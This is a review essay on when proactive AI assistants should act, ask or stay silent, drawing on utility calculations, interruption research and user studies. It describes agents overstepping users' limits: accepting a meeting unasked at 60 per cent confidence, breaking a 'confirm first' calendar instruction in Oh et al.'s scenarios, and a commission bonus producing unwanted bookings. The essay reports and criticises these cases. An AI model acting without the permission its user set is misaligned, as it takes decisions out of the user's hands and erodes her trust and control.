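| Asking is worth 0.8 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| Asking is worth 0.7 | below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |

At low probabilities, the agent behaves as the designer intended and keeps quiet in some cases where it would have asked before. But at 60 per cent, accepting is still worth 0.76 and a question is now worth only 0.7, so the agent accepts the meeting without asking. There is a 40 per cent chance that she didn't want it to, and she is less likely than usual to notice.

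This happens because the agent chooses the best option. Asking was better than silence at one end of the range and better than acting at the other, so when asking is worth less, the agent stays silent over more of the range and also acts over more of it. If asking were worth less than about 0.66, the agent would never ask, and would switch from silence to accepting at 0.43.

The designer lowered the value of asking but should also have lowered the value of an unwanted acceptance. Someone who resents a question while she prepares a presentation will probably resent an unwanted acceptance even more, since she will have to interrupt her work to undo it. To keep the upper threshold at 0.67 when the value of asking falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the value of an unwanted acceptance has to fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Designers who want an agent to bother people less should therefore check whether it will stay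 silent or act when it no longer asks.

A limit on the number of questions can have the same effect, because an agent that reaches the limit has to continue without asking. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such limits on eight language models in customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the customer's attention by 36 to 73 per cent, while the agents still earned 86 to 94 per cent of their previous reward for completing tasks.

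Zhang and colleagues gave each question an effort score of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people judged which of two conversations with the same number of questions took more effort, they agreed with the scores 75 per cent of the time.

These results suggest that agents could drop many of their questions, but the customers had asked for the tasks. An agent that guesses a customer's preference to finish her order presumes less than one that accepts a meeting without being asked. The limits on questions also did not apply to identity checks and confirmations that company policy required. This exception seems worth copying, because an agent that had used up its questions could otherwise skip the most important one.

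### The value of waiting

In Horvitz's basic calculation, the agent makes one choice about one email, but an agent can also stay silent now and speak in an hour. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a sequence of decisions, in which the value of staying silent includes the value of what the agent might usefully do later.

Suppose the email has just arrived and the agent puts the chance that she wants to accept at 50 per cent. By the earlier numbers, silence is worth 0.6, accepting 0.7 and asking 0.8. But silence gets only 0.6 if the agent never comes back to the matter. Suppose instead that she will read the message within the hour, that what she does next will show what she wants, and that an acceptance an hour late is still worth 0.95. Waiting is then worth:

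0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975

Waiting to see what she does is better than asking at once, but the advantage shrinks if her behaviour leaves the agent in doubt, as it often will. Waiting could also be a bad mistake if her colleague needs an answer within minutes. She may answer the email herself before the agent has done anything, which takes her some effort but isn't a serious problem.

*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) describes experiments with bounded deferral, a simple form of waiting in which people accept a limited delay in receiving messages and alerts in return for less disruption. The limit matters because some of the delayed messages may be urgent.

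### The value of a question

A question helps only if the answer could lead the agent to do something different. Tang and colleagues express this as the value of information:

value of asking = expected value with the answer − value without it − cost of asking

The 0.8 in the example might be the value of doing the right thing, 1, minus 0.2 for interrupting the user. If she answers truthfully, the agent always does the right thing, so asking is worth 0.8 whatever she replies. For the busy user, the deduction is 0.3.

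Asking is most useful when the agent is least sure which option is best. At a probability of 0.43, its best option without asking is worth about 0.66, so an answer would add 0.34, which outweighs the 0.2 penalty for interrupting her. At 0.95, accepting is already worth 0.97, so an answer would add only 0.03 and asking would waste her time.

Some questions have no informational value, however likely either answer is. If the agent can read her email but can't reply to it, change her calendar or remind her of anything, it gains nothing by asking whether she wants to go. Tang and colleagues allow that a question may still be worth asking out of politeness or for the sake of the relationship. That is true between colleagues, but it would be a weak justification for most questions from software.

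The value of a question is easier to define than to estimate. Zhang's team also tested agents that compared each question's expected information with a threshold for the burden of asking. In customer service, these agents earned slightly less reward than unrestricted agents (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100), and their questions demanded slightly more attention. Limiting the number of questions more than halved the attention demanded but lowered the average reward further, to 44.7. When the agents also checked each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers, the attention demanded fell by another 13 per cent with little further loss of reward.

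### Permission as a limit

So far the agent has been free to accept the meeting if it is confident enough. A designer might subtract a penalty from the utility of any action the user has not authorised, but this only raises the confidence the agent needs before it acts. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would start accepting at 83 per cent confidence instead of 67 per cent, so an agent that was 90 per cent sure would still accept without permission.

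Tang and colleagues therefore exclude unauthorised actions from the agent's options. The agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent, a change in its scope, or its withdrawal can alter the record, so the user's habit of accepting invitations does not count as permission.

If the user hasn't let the agent reply for her, it can only stay silent or ask a question, however confident it is. The question can include a request for permission to reply. This limit also removes the danger in the busy user's case. The agent would have accepted at 60 per cent confidence, but now it has to ask, because a question is worth 0.7 and silence 0.52.

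Besides needing permission, the agent in this scheme must rule out any action that is too likely to cause severe harm, even if the user has authorised it and the average result would be good. Someone has to decide what counts as severe and how small the probability must be. These judgements are no easier than choosing utilities, but the limit prevents the agent from accepting a small chance of disaster in return for many minor conveniences.

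A fixed threshold on the probability of need can also fail because the agent's help varies in quality. Two emails may be equally likely to need a reply, but if the agent has drafted a good answer to one and a clumsy one to the other, it should offer only the good one. The agent needs to estimate how much better off the user would be with each offer than with silence.

### What an interruption costs

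The 0.7 for the busy user was invented, but since the 1990s researchers have tried to measure how much interruptions disrupt people. The field is called interruptibility research, and much of it began with email alerts and instant messages.

One method is to ask people for a price. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid different interruptions in different states. The system then estimated the user's state from evidence and averaged the prices:

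expected cost = sum over states of (probability of the state × cost of the interruption in that state)

For example, someone might pay a dollar to avoid an alert when she is busy and nothing when she is free. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she is busy, the expected cost of alerting her is 70 cents. The agent can compare this with what the message is worth to her.

The evidence came from the applications in use, typing and mouse movements, the calendar, a microphone, and a camera that tracked whether the person was looking at the screen. Two people watched videos of themselves at work for five hours and rated how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point, as low, medium or high. Models trained on these recordings identified the right level 73 per cent of the time for one person and 64 per cent for the other. Always guessing the most common level would have been right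 53 and 37 per cent of the time.

Those results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and chose the test pieces at random, so most were recorded within seconds of a piece the model had trained on. When Horvitz and Apacible used each person's model on the other, accuracy dropped to 28 and 32 per cent, below simple guessing, so an assistant trained to predict when one person is busy may do poorly with another.

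*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) made it easier to train a personal model of when someone is busy. The program appeared on the screen from time to time and asked the user to click "Busy" or "Not Busy". After several weeks, models for four people were right between 70 and 87 per cent of the time. Training required these interruptions, which the participants found somewhat annoying.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When people switched to email or instant messages after an alert, they spent an average of nearly ten minutes on the message and other diversions. They then took about another ten to sixteen minutes to fully resume their earlier task.

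The study does not show that the alert accounts for the whole 20 to 25 minutes, because it had no comparison with similar moments when no alert arrived. People who ignored an email alert at first and switched several minutes later took about as long to resume their work as those who switched within fifteen seconds. The time may therefore be lost by turning to email, whether or not an alert prompts it. The times also varied greatly around the averages, and many interruptions must have taken up much less time.

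In experiments reported in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) interrupted people at different boundaries within a task and measured the resumption lag, the time they took to resume the task. They used the task's structure to predict this lag. An agent could use such a prediction to choose when to interrupt, for example by waiting until the user finishes a paragraph.

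Time can be a misleading measure, though. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as the personnel manager of an imaginary company. In some sessions, a supervisor kept interrupting them with questions. Not counting the time spent on those questions, people took about 20.5 minutes to answer the emails when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. The interrupted messages were slightly shorter, but they were just as polite and had no more errors.

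The interruptions made people work faster, but their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a twenty-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Questions related to the work were about as disruptive as questions about a company party, so an agent can't assume that a relevant interruption will be less disruptive.

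These studies measure the harm of interruptions in dollars, minutes and points on a stress scale, which can't be converted into one another. An agent that minimised lost minutes might interrupt a person all day and leave her exhausted by the evening. The utility of 0.7 has to combine all of these harms in a single number, which is difficult.

### A cost that went missing

An (2026) argues in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of timing in always-on assistants, that recent work on agents has largely neglected this research. From 1999 to 2017, interruptibility researchers developed careful accounts of the drawbacks of interrupting people, but they had no program that could do much for the person it interrupted. Researchers have had capable agents since 2024. According to An, the two groups hardly cite each other, and the newer one has rediscovered these drawbacks only piecemeal. One project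 penalises false alarms, while others consider mental effort, breaches of social norms or the expense of running the model, and none combines them.

Some recent systems do come close to Horvitz's rule. *PRISM* (2026) speaks only when the probability that the user will accept its help passes a threshold. It calculates this threshold from the harm done by missed help and by false alarms, and it weighs those harms the same way in training and in operation. It produces fewer false alarms than the systems it was compared with while detecting the same share of needs. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for group chats, notes that agents increasingly include a step that decides whether to speak. It also cites Horvitz, as do Tang's survey and Zhang's study, so the two literatures may be starting to connect.

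But the newer measures of interruption often leave out the person's situation. The measure that Zhang and colleagues use penalizes a question equally whether the customer is idle or on a phone call. The earlier researchers thought this difference was the main thing to measure. In a group chat, one remark from an agent also takes up the attention of everyone in the conversation, including people who have no use for it.

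An thinks the main obstacle is evaluation. In mobile health, researchers can randomly send or withhold a prompt and measure the effect on an outcome they have already validated. An exercise app, for example, might learn when reminders work by comparing how far people walk with and without them. Nobody has a comparable outcome for a general assistant. If an agent mentions a Thursday meeting, it isn't obvious what to measure afterwards to find out whether it was right to speak.

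### Who sets the utilities

The rule works only as well as the utilities someone chooses for it. LookOut came with default values, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. The BusyBody researchers suggested a slider for setting the expected cost at which the computer should hold messages back. Few people would want to fill in a table of utilities for every kind of email, so most would probably keep the defaults.

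People may also choose badly for themselves. The employees in Iqbal and Horvitz's study seemed largely unaware of how long their diversions lasted. Someone who thinks an alert takes thirty seconds of her time will set a lower price on it than someone who knows it often takes ten minutes.

In an agent that runs on a language model, the numbers may not be written down. The provider might instruct the model to speak when something seems important and leave the rest to its training. Horvitz observes that even a threshold chosen directly implies utilities. In the first example, a question gains 0.6 when the user wanted help and loses 0.2 when she didn't. An agent that starts asking when the chance that she wants help reaches 25 per cent therefore accepts three useless questions for each useful one, whether or not anyone intended this.

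Horvitz meant the utilities to represent value to the user, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they do. Suppose a provider earns more when people interact with its assistant, and the agent's utilities include a bonus of 0.15 whenever it asks or acts. The agent then assigns a question a utility of 0.95, which exceeds that of silence once the probability passes 0.0625. At that threshold, it asks fifteen useless questions for every useful one, even though silence is worth about 0.95 to the user and a question only 0.8.

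A commission would distort the choice differently. If the provider earned money from completed bookings, and this added 0.1 to the value of acting but nothing to the value of asking, the threshold for acting would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. The agent would ask the user fewer questions, which might make it seem more considerate, but it would also make more bookings she didn't want.

A provider could unintentionally produce similar effects by training an agent on how often people accept its offers. Tang and colleagues warn against treating acceptance, engagement or trust as rewards to maximise. An agent can raise its acceptance rate by choosing people who are easy to persuade, or by presenting its suggestion as the default. Its record of mistakes is also one-sided, because people may reject a bad suggestion but usually don't respond when the agent stays silent at a moment they needed help.

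An agent with a bonus for engagement still follows the rule exactly, so an outsider could not detect the bonus by checking its arithmetic. Its behaviour would be better evidence. If the agent recorded its estimated probability every time it spoke or stayed silent, an auditor could find the probability at which it began to ask, and from that work out how many useless questions it would ask for each useful one. The user could then decide whether that ratio was acceptable to her.

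## How people respond to suggestions they did not request

To apply Horvitz's rule, designers must assign a value to an unwanted suggestion, and they can only guess at it until they see how people react. Microsoft learned this from the Office Assistant, which many of its customers came to hate. Since 2024, researchers have tested newer assistants on programmers, writers and people wearing headsets, in studies lasting a week at most.

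### Why people disliked the Office Assistant

The Office Assistant's most notorious offer came when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. An animated paperclip then appeared with a message that the person seemed to be writing a letter. This was probably correct, but the help it offered was no use. In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, a member of the Office team recalls this as the feature's real mistake, because starting a letter was among the simplest things anyone did in Word. Word already showed a tip about letters across the top of the screen, and anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms, full of options that mostly went unused.

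This offer apparently followed a fixed series of keystrokes, so, like a timer, it was not proactive by Tang and colleagues' definition. The paperclip also delivered ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so people kept seeing it even when it had no advice.

In *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz (2005) combined interviews with Word users and an experiment with several on-screen characters. He found that people's reactions depended on how a program was labelled, whether it looked like a character, and whether it told jokes or followed social etiquette. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he concluded that the Assistant was "almost a textbook case of what not to do". An abstract on Microsoft's research site describes the Assistant as disruptive and unable to adapt to its environment.

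Microsoft based Clippy partly on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who found that people treat computers much as they treat other people. Nass recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that by 1998 the company was asking him for evidence that anyone could improve the character.

These accounts give many reasons for disliking the Assistant, but they don't show how much of the hatred was due to unrequested help, because users were also reacting to its looks, manners and poor advice.

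### Programmers

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of unrequested help with 65 students in the United States, who wrote Python programs in a web-based editor. Each student spent twenty minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which answered only when asked, and twenty with one that also made suggestions, in random order.

The suggesting assistant normally waited until the student had stopped typing for five seconds. It then showed one-line summaries of suggestions, such as a possible bug fix, which the student could open, copy or ignore. It offered help at once if the student's program produced an error.

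Each student tried one of three versions. The basic version left at least twenty seconds between rounds of suggestions. The second added a preview of how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third had no preview and made more suggestions at shorter intervals.

| Version | Minimum gap | Suggestions per round | Gain in tests passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
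|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Insistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The gains have margins of error of five or six points, so the differences between versions may be due to chance. Students' preferences differed more clearly. The insistent version helped them about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat, and some called it distracting or annoying. Measuring only the work completed would have missed this. Similarly, the people interrupted while writing emails in Mark and colleagues' study worked faster but under more stress, which a measure of speed alone would not have shown.

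Students opened more suggestions from the insistent version than from the basic version (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer of them into their code (2.1 against 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the insistent version drew more attention to its suggestions, but they were less useful.

The comparison with ordinary chat is not entirely fair, because the ordinary assistant could not see the student's code, and one student called it "pretty useless" for this reason. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting an assistant read the code, whether or not it makes suggestions unprompted. Comparing the three versions with one another avoids this problem, since all of them could read the code. But Chen and colleagues also removed some guiding instructions from the insistent version, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only reason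 students disliked it.

Professional programmers working on their own projects are harder to study, because each is doing a different task. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 of them for five days. The programmers used a JetBrains editor to which the researchers had added an assistant that suggested improvements to code quality. The assistant could offer a suggestion when a programmer gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, rejected an edit the AI had made, or committed code, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history.

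The assistant made 229 suggestions. Programmers engaged with 52 per cent of those that followed a commit, and dismissed 62 per cent of those that followed a rejected edit. This fits the earlier laboratory finding that people recover more easily from interruptions at a boundary between tasks. A programmer in the pilot interviews said that writing code and improving it were separate jobs, and that review should wait until the code felt ready.

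Timing may not explain the whole difference, though. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit has a reason to doubt its next suggestion. The suggestions also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered a review of the finished changes, while after a rejection it defended the original edit or proposed an alternative.

Kuo and colleagues also found that programmers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for an answer they had requested. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what people were thinking about. The difference may also arise because people ask about their harder problems, and the answers take longer to read. A fairer test would give the same advice to some programmers on request and to others unasked.

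### Writers

Writing is more personal than passing a set of tests, and writers may care more about who had the idea. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let people design their own unrequested help. Sixteen employees of a large software company used an experimental editor for a week on any non-confidential writing they chose.

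Each participant created "partners" with particular jobs, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument. The participant chose which events would trigger a check for whether to involve a partner: a pause, the end of a sentence, or the selection of text. They also described in ordinary words when the partner would be useful, for example when a claim lacked support. At each chosen event, a language model read the draft and the last fifteen seconds of typing, and activated at most two partners whose descriptions fitted.

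An activated partner appeared as a small tag beside the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after fifteen seconds. If the writer clicked it, the partner briefly described what the writer seemed to be doing and asked a question, such as how an anecdote about a tennis player's training might illustrate the point just made. The writer could reply or ask the partner to change the draft.

The editor displayed 1,100 of these tags, and the writers ignored 58 per cent of them. Their responses depended on the event that prompted the tag.

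| Event | Tags shown | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the partner to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 55.9% | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35.2% | 10.3% | 54.5% |

A pause is ambiguous, as Lumière's designers also found. Selecting a passage at least shows which words the writer is concerned with, and it is close to a request.

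The writers nevertheless rated the suggestions an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. They apparently didn't mind ignoring most of the tags, because it took no effort. Their ratings complicate Coco's practice of treating an ignored suggestion as evidence that the agent should have stayed silent. A writer may be content with an assistant whose offers she usually declines, as long as she can decline them by doing nothing.

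The writers also liked the questions, which one described as leaving everything "under control". But questions are little help to writers who don't know enough to answer them. One said that if she had missed something because she had never heard of it, the partner would have to tell her what it was. Some were wary of the button that made a partner write for them. One avoided it when he wanted to develop his own ideas, and thought the editor should not always offer it because people would get used to clicking it.

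Zhang and colleagues did not compare the partners with an ordinary chatbot or with no help, so their study can't show whether the partners improved anyone's writing. *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University, compared two kinds of unrequested help. Thirty volunteers worked in fifteen pairs. One member of each pair outlined stories with an AI, while the other secretly chose the AI's suggestions. The hidden helper could see the writer's face and screen and hear the writer thinking aloud. A language model drafted suggestions, which the helper could send, edit or replace.

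Each writer had two 45-minute sessions. In one, the suggestions were possible next sentences, which the writer could add to the story with a click. In the other, they were questions about where the plot might go, which the writer could not paste in. The order varied between pairs.

Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership when they received questions rather than ready-made sentences. They also thought that their writing skills improved more, although nobody tested this. However, they reported more mental effort, felt more time pressure, and thought that the AI contributed less. One participant felt more in control with the ready-made sentences.

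Across sessions, the more a writer felt that the AI had contributed, the less autonomy the writer tended to report. Some writers gave high ratings for both. Yin and colleagues suspected that in those cases the AI had prompted people to have ideas of their own, and they tried to measure this as follows:

inspiration = creativity gain / AI contribution

AI contribution here is how closely the writer's next words resembled the suggestions. Creativity gain adds up how far each new stretch of text departs from the text before it:

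departure = sum over words *k* of *P*(*k*) × log(*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*))

*P*(*k*) is how often the word *k* occurs in the new text, and *Q*(*k*) is how often it occurred previously. Sessions with higher inspiration scores tended to have higher combined ratings for autonomy and AI contribution. The score is a clever attempt to measure indirect influence, but it detects new vocabulary rather than good ideas, so a writer who abruptly changed the subject would score well.

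After a suggestion, writers also typed at about 1.2 times their average speed for the session. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that suggestions helped people who were stuck, and eight of the fifteen writers said they did. But the helpers often waited for a frown or a pause before sending a suggestion, and a person who has stopped typing will usually speed up again anyway. To measure the effect of the suggestions, the researchers would have needed to withhold some of them at similar moments.

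Even these helpers, with a view of the writer's face, often got the timing wrong. Suggestions took time to prepare and could refer to a passage the writer had already moved on from. One writer complained that suggested plot twists came too late for her to revise what she had written.

Writers might also prefer questions for a psychological reason. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews research on help between people, which distinguishes requested from unrequested help. Unrequested help can imply that the recipient isn't competent to manage alone, especially if the helper has higher status. People may then think less of the helper and be less willing to accept the help. The effect should be strongest in tasks that matter to a person's identity. A novelist may therefore resent an unrequested paragraph in her novel, even a good one, though she would happily accept one in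 a tax return.

### The form of a suggestion

The faded tags in Zhang's editor and the paperclip in Word suggest that the form of an offer matters as much as its content. In *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025), Google researchers describe an assistant for augmented-reality headsets, which display information over the wearer's surroundings. The assistant chooses the form of each suggestion to suit the setting.

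The assistant analyses the headset's camera view and the noise level. A language model then chooses what to suggest, whether to present it as an icon, a yes-or-no question or several choices, and whether to use sound, pictures or both. The assistant also selects how the wearer can respond. For example, someone with her hands in a mixing bowl can nod to accept a suggestion, and someone in a noisy restaurant sees an icon instead of hearing a voice.

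Ten people tried it in twelve scenarios, including choosing from a menu, visiting a museum and exercising. Some scenarios were 360-degree videos and others were physical sets. For comparison, the participants also used an assistant they had to address aloud.

Users rated the mental demand of the adaptive assistant at 21.1 on a 100-point scale, against 65.0 for the voice assistant. They also preferred the adaptive assistant, rating it 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 3.8. But exchanges with it took longer, at 28.5 seconds compared with 16.4, because it had to make a suggestion and wait for the wearer to confirm it. The two had similar scores for general usability.

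People will evidently give up some speed to avoid thinking of a question and saying it aloud in public. The study's design doesn't separate the benefit of adapting to the setting from the benefit of speaking first, because the voice assistant did neither. An assistant that made the same suggestions in a fixed form would have been a useful third condition. Du and Lee also staged situations where help was likely to be welcome, whereas a headset worn all day would have many more chances to offer an unneeded translation.

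### Help overnight and broken instructions

An agent can do some of its work long before it shows anyone the result. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals to judge agents that differed in when they worked and how much freedom they took. The participants, nearly all of whom had used AI agents before, read 14 written scenarios and answered as if they were the user, rather than working with an agent.

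In one scenario, the user is finishing a job application that needs eight points of her daily AI allowance. The agent could write up her work history for the next application now, but this would use six points and leave her only four. It could also wait and do the work overnight, after the allowance renews. Similar scenarios involve experiments that share a computer's processors and a video that needs the user's laptop.

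Participants accepted immediate help in 26.7 per cent of cases when it was correct but competed with ongoing work. They accepted help prepared during idle time in 97.8 per cent of cases, even when it needed correction the next day. The gap is not very surprising, since the immediate help interfered with more urgent work. A more informative comparison used immediate help that threatened neither a deadline nor the user's computing resources and took only ten minutes to review. Participants still preferred idle-time help in 64.4 per cent of those cases. One participant who preferred immediate help liked being able to correct the agent before it spent the night going in the wrong direction.

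Other scenarios tested what happens when an agent ignores the user's limits on what it may do. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and tells her afterwards. The session is at a sensible time and nothing goes wrong.

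Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in each simulated week. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent broke a user's instruction it had previously followed, and rose by 1.27 when an agent returned to following the instruction. In one sequence with a single lapse in the middle, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate. They seem to have judged the action and the agent separately. One participant explained that the agent had done well this time but could always lapse again.

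Asking too often also counted as breaking an instruction if the user had told the agent to go ahead. One participant stopped trusting an agent that twice sought approval after being told not to. But participants were more willing to accept a needless question than an unauthorised action in exchange for better work. Oh and colleagues made them choose between an agent that followed the user's instruction but left something out, and one that did complete work but broke the instruction. When the user had required approval, participants chose the obedient agent 68.3 per cent of the time. When the user had told the agent to act alone, and the other agent asked needlessly, they chose the obedient one only 15.0 per cent of the time.

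Participants read about the calendar entry rather than finding it themselves. The questionnaire repeated the user's instruction and asked directly whether the agent should have checked first, which may have made a small lapse seem more serious than it would in everyday use. A person might not notice the entry, or might be furious because the session clashed with a birthday. The figures are better evidence that people care about such instructions than of how many points their trust will fall after a mistake.

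### Timing, relevance and control

The studies support offering help at the end of a piece of work, but they also show that timing is hard to separate from relevance. The writers in Zhang's study judged a suggestion well timed if it matched what they were trying to do, whatever event had prompted it. A person who complains of an interruption may therefore mean that the suggestion was useless. The offer to help with a letter, for example, would still have been unwelcome at a better moment.

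People can also be dissatisfied when an agent stays silent. One of the writers recalled wanting a partner to appear when none did. Some of Chen's students valued suggestions because they hadn't known what to ask. The suggestions that students formally accepted were most often ideas for new features or warnings of hidden bugs, and hardly ever explanations of code they already had. Students formally accepted only 69 suggestions, but it makes sense that people would value something they can act on and might have missed.

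People in these studies wanted different kinds of control. Writers wanted to decide what went into the text, students wanted to turn the suggestions off or see them less often, and Oh's participants wanted the agent to remember what they had told it. None of this requires the agent to wait for a request every time. The evidence for unrequested offers that people can easily ignore is fairly good, at least among volunteers who are used to AI. There is much less evidence on unrequested actions, because people in the programming and writing studies still decided what to accept.

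### Dependence and lasting annoyance

The writers in Zhang's study grew more satisfied over the week, but they averaged only about four sessions each. Over dozens of sessions, people might tire of an assistant, or they might come to like it more as they learn when to ignore it. Participants in a paid study also have a reason to keep going, and Chen's students could not switch the assistant off, so the trials could not measure how many people would have stopped using it.

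According to Hardcore Software, Microsoft's Office team tested the Assistant more intensively than any earlier feature, in several countries, and tried to find out how often it should appear. People still came to hate it. Laboratory sessions could evidently miss how people would feel about seeing the same paperclip every working day.

Dependence may be harder to detect, because a person who relies on an assistant may be happy with it. One of Chen's students feared that constant suggestions would leave programmers unable to understand their own code. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about writers who let an assistant decide what is wrong with a draft and what to do next. A writer who ignores every suggested sentence could still lose the habit of looking for weak arguments if the assistant always found them first.

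To test for this, researchers could give one group of writers unrequested help for several months, give another group the same help only on request, and then take it away from both. If the first group then missed more faults in an unfamiliar draft than the second, they would have lost some of their skill, even if they had liked the assistant.

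## Who keeps control when an agent acts

An agent that sends a reply without first showing its user a draft makes the decision for her. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated how much of this work people should hand over to software. Ben Shneiderman ran a laboratory at the University of Maryland that studied how people use computers, and Pattie Maes had founded the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. They debated the question at two conferences that year and took questions from the audience.

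### The case for delegation

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect almost at once and can easily reverse it. One of his examples, FilmFinder, displayed about 1,500 films as coloured marks arranged by year and popularity, and a person moved sliders until only a few were left. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, his team saw odd lines of marks and suspected a bug, but the lines were drug arrests that one county had handled together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice.

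Maes gave four ways in which agents differ from ordinary software. They are personalised to a user's habits and interests, and proactive, because they use this information to act without being prompted. They are also long-lived, so they keep running while the user does something else, and they adapt as the user's interests change.

She thought people would need such programs because they had too much to keep track of. Twenty years earlier, the typical user was a professional, and files on the computer stayed where the user had put them. By 1997 the Web was changing constantly, and many of the new users could not program a video recorder. She argued that people with too much work eventually have to delegate some of it, as her colleagues did to their students.

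Her laboratory had built several agents to show what she meant:

- Letizia watched someone browse the Web and collected keywords from the pages. It then followed links ahead of the reader, so a scuba diver looking at an entertainment site might learn that one link led to pages about diving in Florida.
- The Remembrance Agent ran inside a text editor. When a person opened an email, it brought up earlier messages from the same sender, one of which she might have forgotten to answer.
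- Kasbah was a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. Maes's group had tried it with 200 people.

Letizia and the Remembrance Agent acted unprompted, but only to show people information. Kasbah's agents could haggle on their own, but the seller set the goal and the lowest price. None of these agents both chose a goal and acted on it in the outside world, as an agent would by accepting the Thursday meeting unasked.

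### Objections and replies

Maes answered several criticisms of agents in her opening speech. One was that a good enough interface would make them unnecessary. She replied that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She also thought she and Shneiderman had different users in mind. He mostly designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she was thinking of people who spent a couple of hours a week on a Web that nobody had organised.

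Another critic, Jaron Lanier, feared that agents would make people stupid. Maes admitted that someone who never repairs a car won't learn about cars, but she didn't mind as long as she could always call a mechanic. Her reply is fair for cars, since any driver can tell whether the car starts. It is weaker when judging the result takes the skill the user has lost. A person who has forgotten how to write a tactful refusal may not notice that her agent's is rude.

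She rejected the charge that using an agent means giving up all control. She compared the user to a mechanic's customer, who decides to have a repair and gives up only the details of how it is done. But this comparison covers only work that somebody has requested. A mechanic who noticed worn brakes during an oil change would normally call the customer before replacing them.

Shneiderman's strongest objection, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, was that even occasional unexpected behaviour puts people off. They have to stop and see what has happened, and they may worry about what the program will change next or whether they can undo it. He accepted that a program could ask before each change, but expected the questions to annoy people and break their concentration. He also mentioned pilots who switch off their automatic systems.

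When a member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she worked on problems where a mistake would do little harm, such as recommending the wrong Web page. She thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing, so she looked for tasks where they didn't have to. This was a sensible way to choose projects in 1997, but it doesn't support the case for an agent that pays bills.

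Shneiderman also disliked the way people talked about agents. He could point to newspaper articles that blamed the computer for failures that, in his view, either programmers or operators cause. He thought the phrase "intelligent, autonomous agents" and animated characters encouraged this. Maes replied that the most successful agents were practically invisible and that people should take responsibility for the agents they use. She did not see why the problem was specific to agents.

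### Where they agreed

By the end of the debate, an audience member was asking about a "Shneider-Maes" position. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about programs that adapt to their users. He wanted the part people see to be predictable, but he accepted that clever, changeable processes could run underneath. For example, a driver turns the key and the car starts, while the engine's computer adjusts to the temperature without notifying her.

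Maes insisted that an agent does not replace a good interface, and that users must be able to understand what the agent does, take control when they want to, and bypass it. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like while the sliders still worked. Shneiderman praised her design principles, especially letting users see the agent's model of them, but complained that few agent builders followed them.

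Their compromise suits some of the work on the Thursday email. The agent can search the calendar for free hours beneath the interface, since few people would want to watch it do so. But the user needs to see the reply, because a colleague will read it and rearrange his afternoon. The engine computer is a poor comparison for this step, since drivers have no opinion about the fuel mixture but may have strong opinions about what is sent under their names.

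### Preparing, suggesting and executing

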